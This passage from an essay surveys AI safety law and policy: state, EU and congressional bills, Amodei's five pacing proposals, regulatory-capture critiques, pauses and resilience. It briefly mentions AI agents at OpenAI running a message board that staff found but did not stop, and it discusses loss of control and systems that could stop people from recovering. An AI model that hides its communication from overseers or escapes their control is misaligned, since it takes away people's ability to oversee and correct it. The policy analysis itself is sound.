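| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, and yearly independent audits from 2028 |
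| EU code of practice | A voluntary way to comply with binding law | Assess and reduce severe risks, set criteria for accepting them, report serious incidents |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before Congress | Independent evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill before Congress | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

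The state laws mainly require disclosure. Large developers must explain their thresholds, but the laws do not set an acceptable level of risk. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

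The EU's code goes somewhat further. A company that signs it must write down in advance which risks it would find unacceptable, and must not go ahead with a model that poses them. The company chooses the criteria, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the law behind the code. Every signatory must assess four risks named in the code, including loss of control, and must also look for others.

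Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models. They think the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that the White House has some informal say over releases. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, partly because it could limit the growth of capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, which together would allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to others.

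The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was meant to set uniform national rules and avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). None of the present proposals would override stronger state laws. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but one academic interviewed in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expects the administration to veto anything they pass.

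Slow political institutions are another problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Most of the SAFE AI Act would start only after 18 months, although emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately. If the relevant ability doubled every three months, as models' efficiency at choosing experiments recently has, it would grow 64-fold in those 18 months.

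These laws can still help with hazards their drafters did not foresee. Incident reports and protected whistleblowers can make one company's private discovery known to every company, and regulators can issue emergency orders without waiting for a new statute. But in each case somebody has to notice the hazard while there is still time to act.

### Slowing down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, so that society would have "the option to buy time". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that each company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone.

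This request is modest and fits the calculation about waiting. An option to slow down is valuable even to someone who doubts it will be needed, as long as it doesn't cost too much to prepare. It could also work against an unidentified hazard, because people who see something alarming can use the same tools whatever the cause. But if a system gave no visible warning, nobody would have a reason to use them.

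Amodei, who signed the statement, has since proposed something more definite. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first and because the benefits are so large. He proposes five elements for a law instead, which Stanton sets out:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
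2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Outside evaluators work inside companies with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build its successors.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

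The evaluators are probably the best of these against unknown hazards. Mandatory tests would focus on named risks such as biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, whereas a person who sees the daily work can notice something that isn't on a list. An evaluator at OpenAI might have found the agents' message board. But OpenAI's own staff did find it and saw no need to stop the run, so an evaluator would also need someone to take the warning seriously.

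A waiting period can reveal hazards too, if people run and watch the model during it. Suppose an unknown fault shows itself at random, once every 60 days on average. The chance of seeing it within w days is

1 − e^(−w/60)

Anthropic now waits 14 days after training before it lets a model do research on improving future models, which gives a 21% chance. A wait of 90 days, the longest Amodei suggests for legislation, gives 78%. Neither wait would reveal a fault that appears only when the model is much more capable or has more freedom.

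Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the legislation but doubts the strategy behind it. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's good practices. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same, and that even its best practices are badly inadequate. He has a point about unknown hazards, because careful management reduces the risks that managers know how to manage, while Amodei mostly asserts that the remaining risks can be very small.

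### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry bending rules to its own advantage, for example by making them too expensive for smaller competitors to follow (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Sacks had already pointed out that companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). In an interview, he said the fears were "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

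People can reasonably distrust a company that helps write its own rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and arguably worse than current law at keeping a dangerous model off the market. That assessment supports the suspicion that Anthropic was looking after its own interests, but it is evidence for writing a stronger law without Anthropic's draft, not for having no law.

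Sacks is also partly right that companies can slow down alone. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, and Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. But these delays lasted only weeks, and a company that stopped for years would probably just lose its customers. Stanton quotes Amodei's answer that one company's defection could put the public at risk. If ten companies each had an independent 95% chance of behaving safely, the chance that all ten did would be about 60%.

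Leaving safety to developers relies on the people who are most likely to discover an unidentified hazard but also have the most to lose by stopping. The threat of lawsuits gives them some reason to be careful, but no court could award damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the legal system.

### Pausing or banning superintelligence

Others want to stop or slow AI development. MIRI calls for a worldwide halt to superintelligence development, and Irving wants a pause now. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. A new campaign called Team Human demands an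 international agreement to slow AI down.

An effective ban on superintelligence would offer the best protection against its unidentified hazards, because it would work even if no one knew what they were.

A ban would be hard to make effective. Inspectors would have to recognise a forbidden system before anyone finished it, and a dangerous ability might emerge unexpectedly in a permitted one. If only some countries obeyed, the most dangerous work might move to less careful places. A ban would also leave present models running, with whatever unknown hazards they have.

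A pause also needs a rule for ending it. A pause that lasts until nobody can imagine a disaster is effectively a permanent ban, and one that ends on a fixed date may delay the technology's benefits without teaching people much. A better rule would name the evidence that would justify resuming, such as a reliable way to read a model's goals. That evidence would still leave people uncertain about hazards it doesn't cover, so they would eventually have to accept some uncertainty or give up the technology.

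### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should concentrate on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly even when the technology advances quickly. They also warn that restricting powerful models to a few companies creates single points of failure.

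Resilience does not require predicting the cause of a disaster. A hospital that can work without its computers for a week is better prepared for a rogue agent, a criminal or a flood. Many resilience measures are worth having even if fears about superintelligence turn out to be wrong, so people who disagree about the risk can agree on them.

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), physicist Michael Nielsen calls a similar view the best sceptical response to one of his own disaster scenarios. People have usually allowed innovation and dealt with problems as they appeared, as they did with the ozone hole, and for every failure like leaded petrol there are thousands of successes. But the strategy works only if capabilities improve slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Experts can also misjudge a new technology, as Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert, did when he assured President Truman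 that the atomic bomb would never go off.

Nielsen's deeper worry is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. A superintelligence might discover one even if it did exactly what its users asked. Nobody knows of such a recipe today. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) explains why demanding a detailed example does not settle the matter, because finding a route to disaster that people can already describe does not take superhuman intelligence. This is a good reason not to dismiss unknown unknowns, but it is not evidence that a particular one exists.

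People can sometimes stop dangerous research before it causes harm. Researchers had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of ordinary molecules, when some of them realised that immune systems might not recognise such bacteria. They published a warning and abandoned the work. They could work out the danger in advance from what they already knew about biology. Nobody yet understands trained networks well enough to count on foreseeing their dangers in the same way.

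Nielsen and the two Princeton researchers therefore disagree mostly about speed and about whether the first serious failure would be survivable. Models have advanced very quickly since 2025, and over a billion people now use them, so a slow response looks less safe. Hospitals and power companies can still prepare for many accidents without settling the argument, but their preparations would be of little use against a system that could prevent people from recovering.
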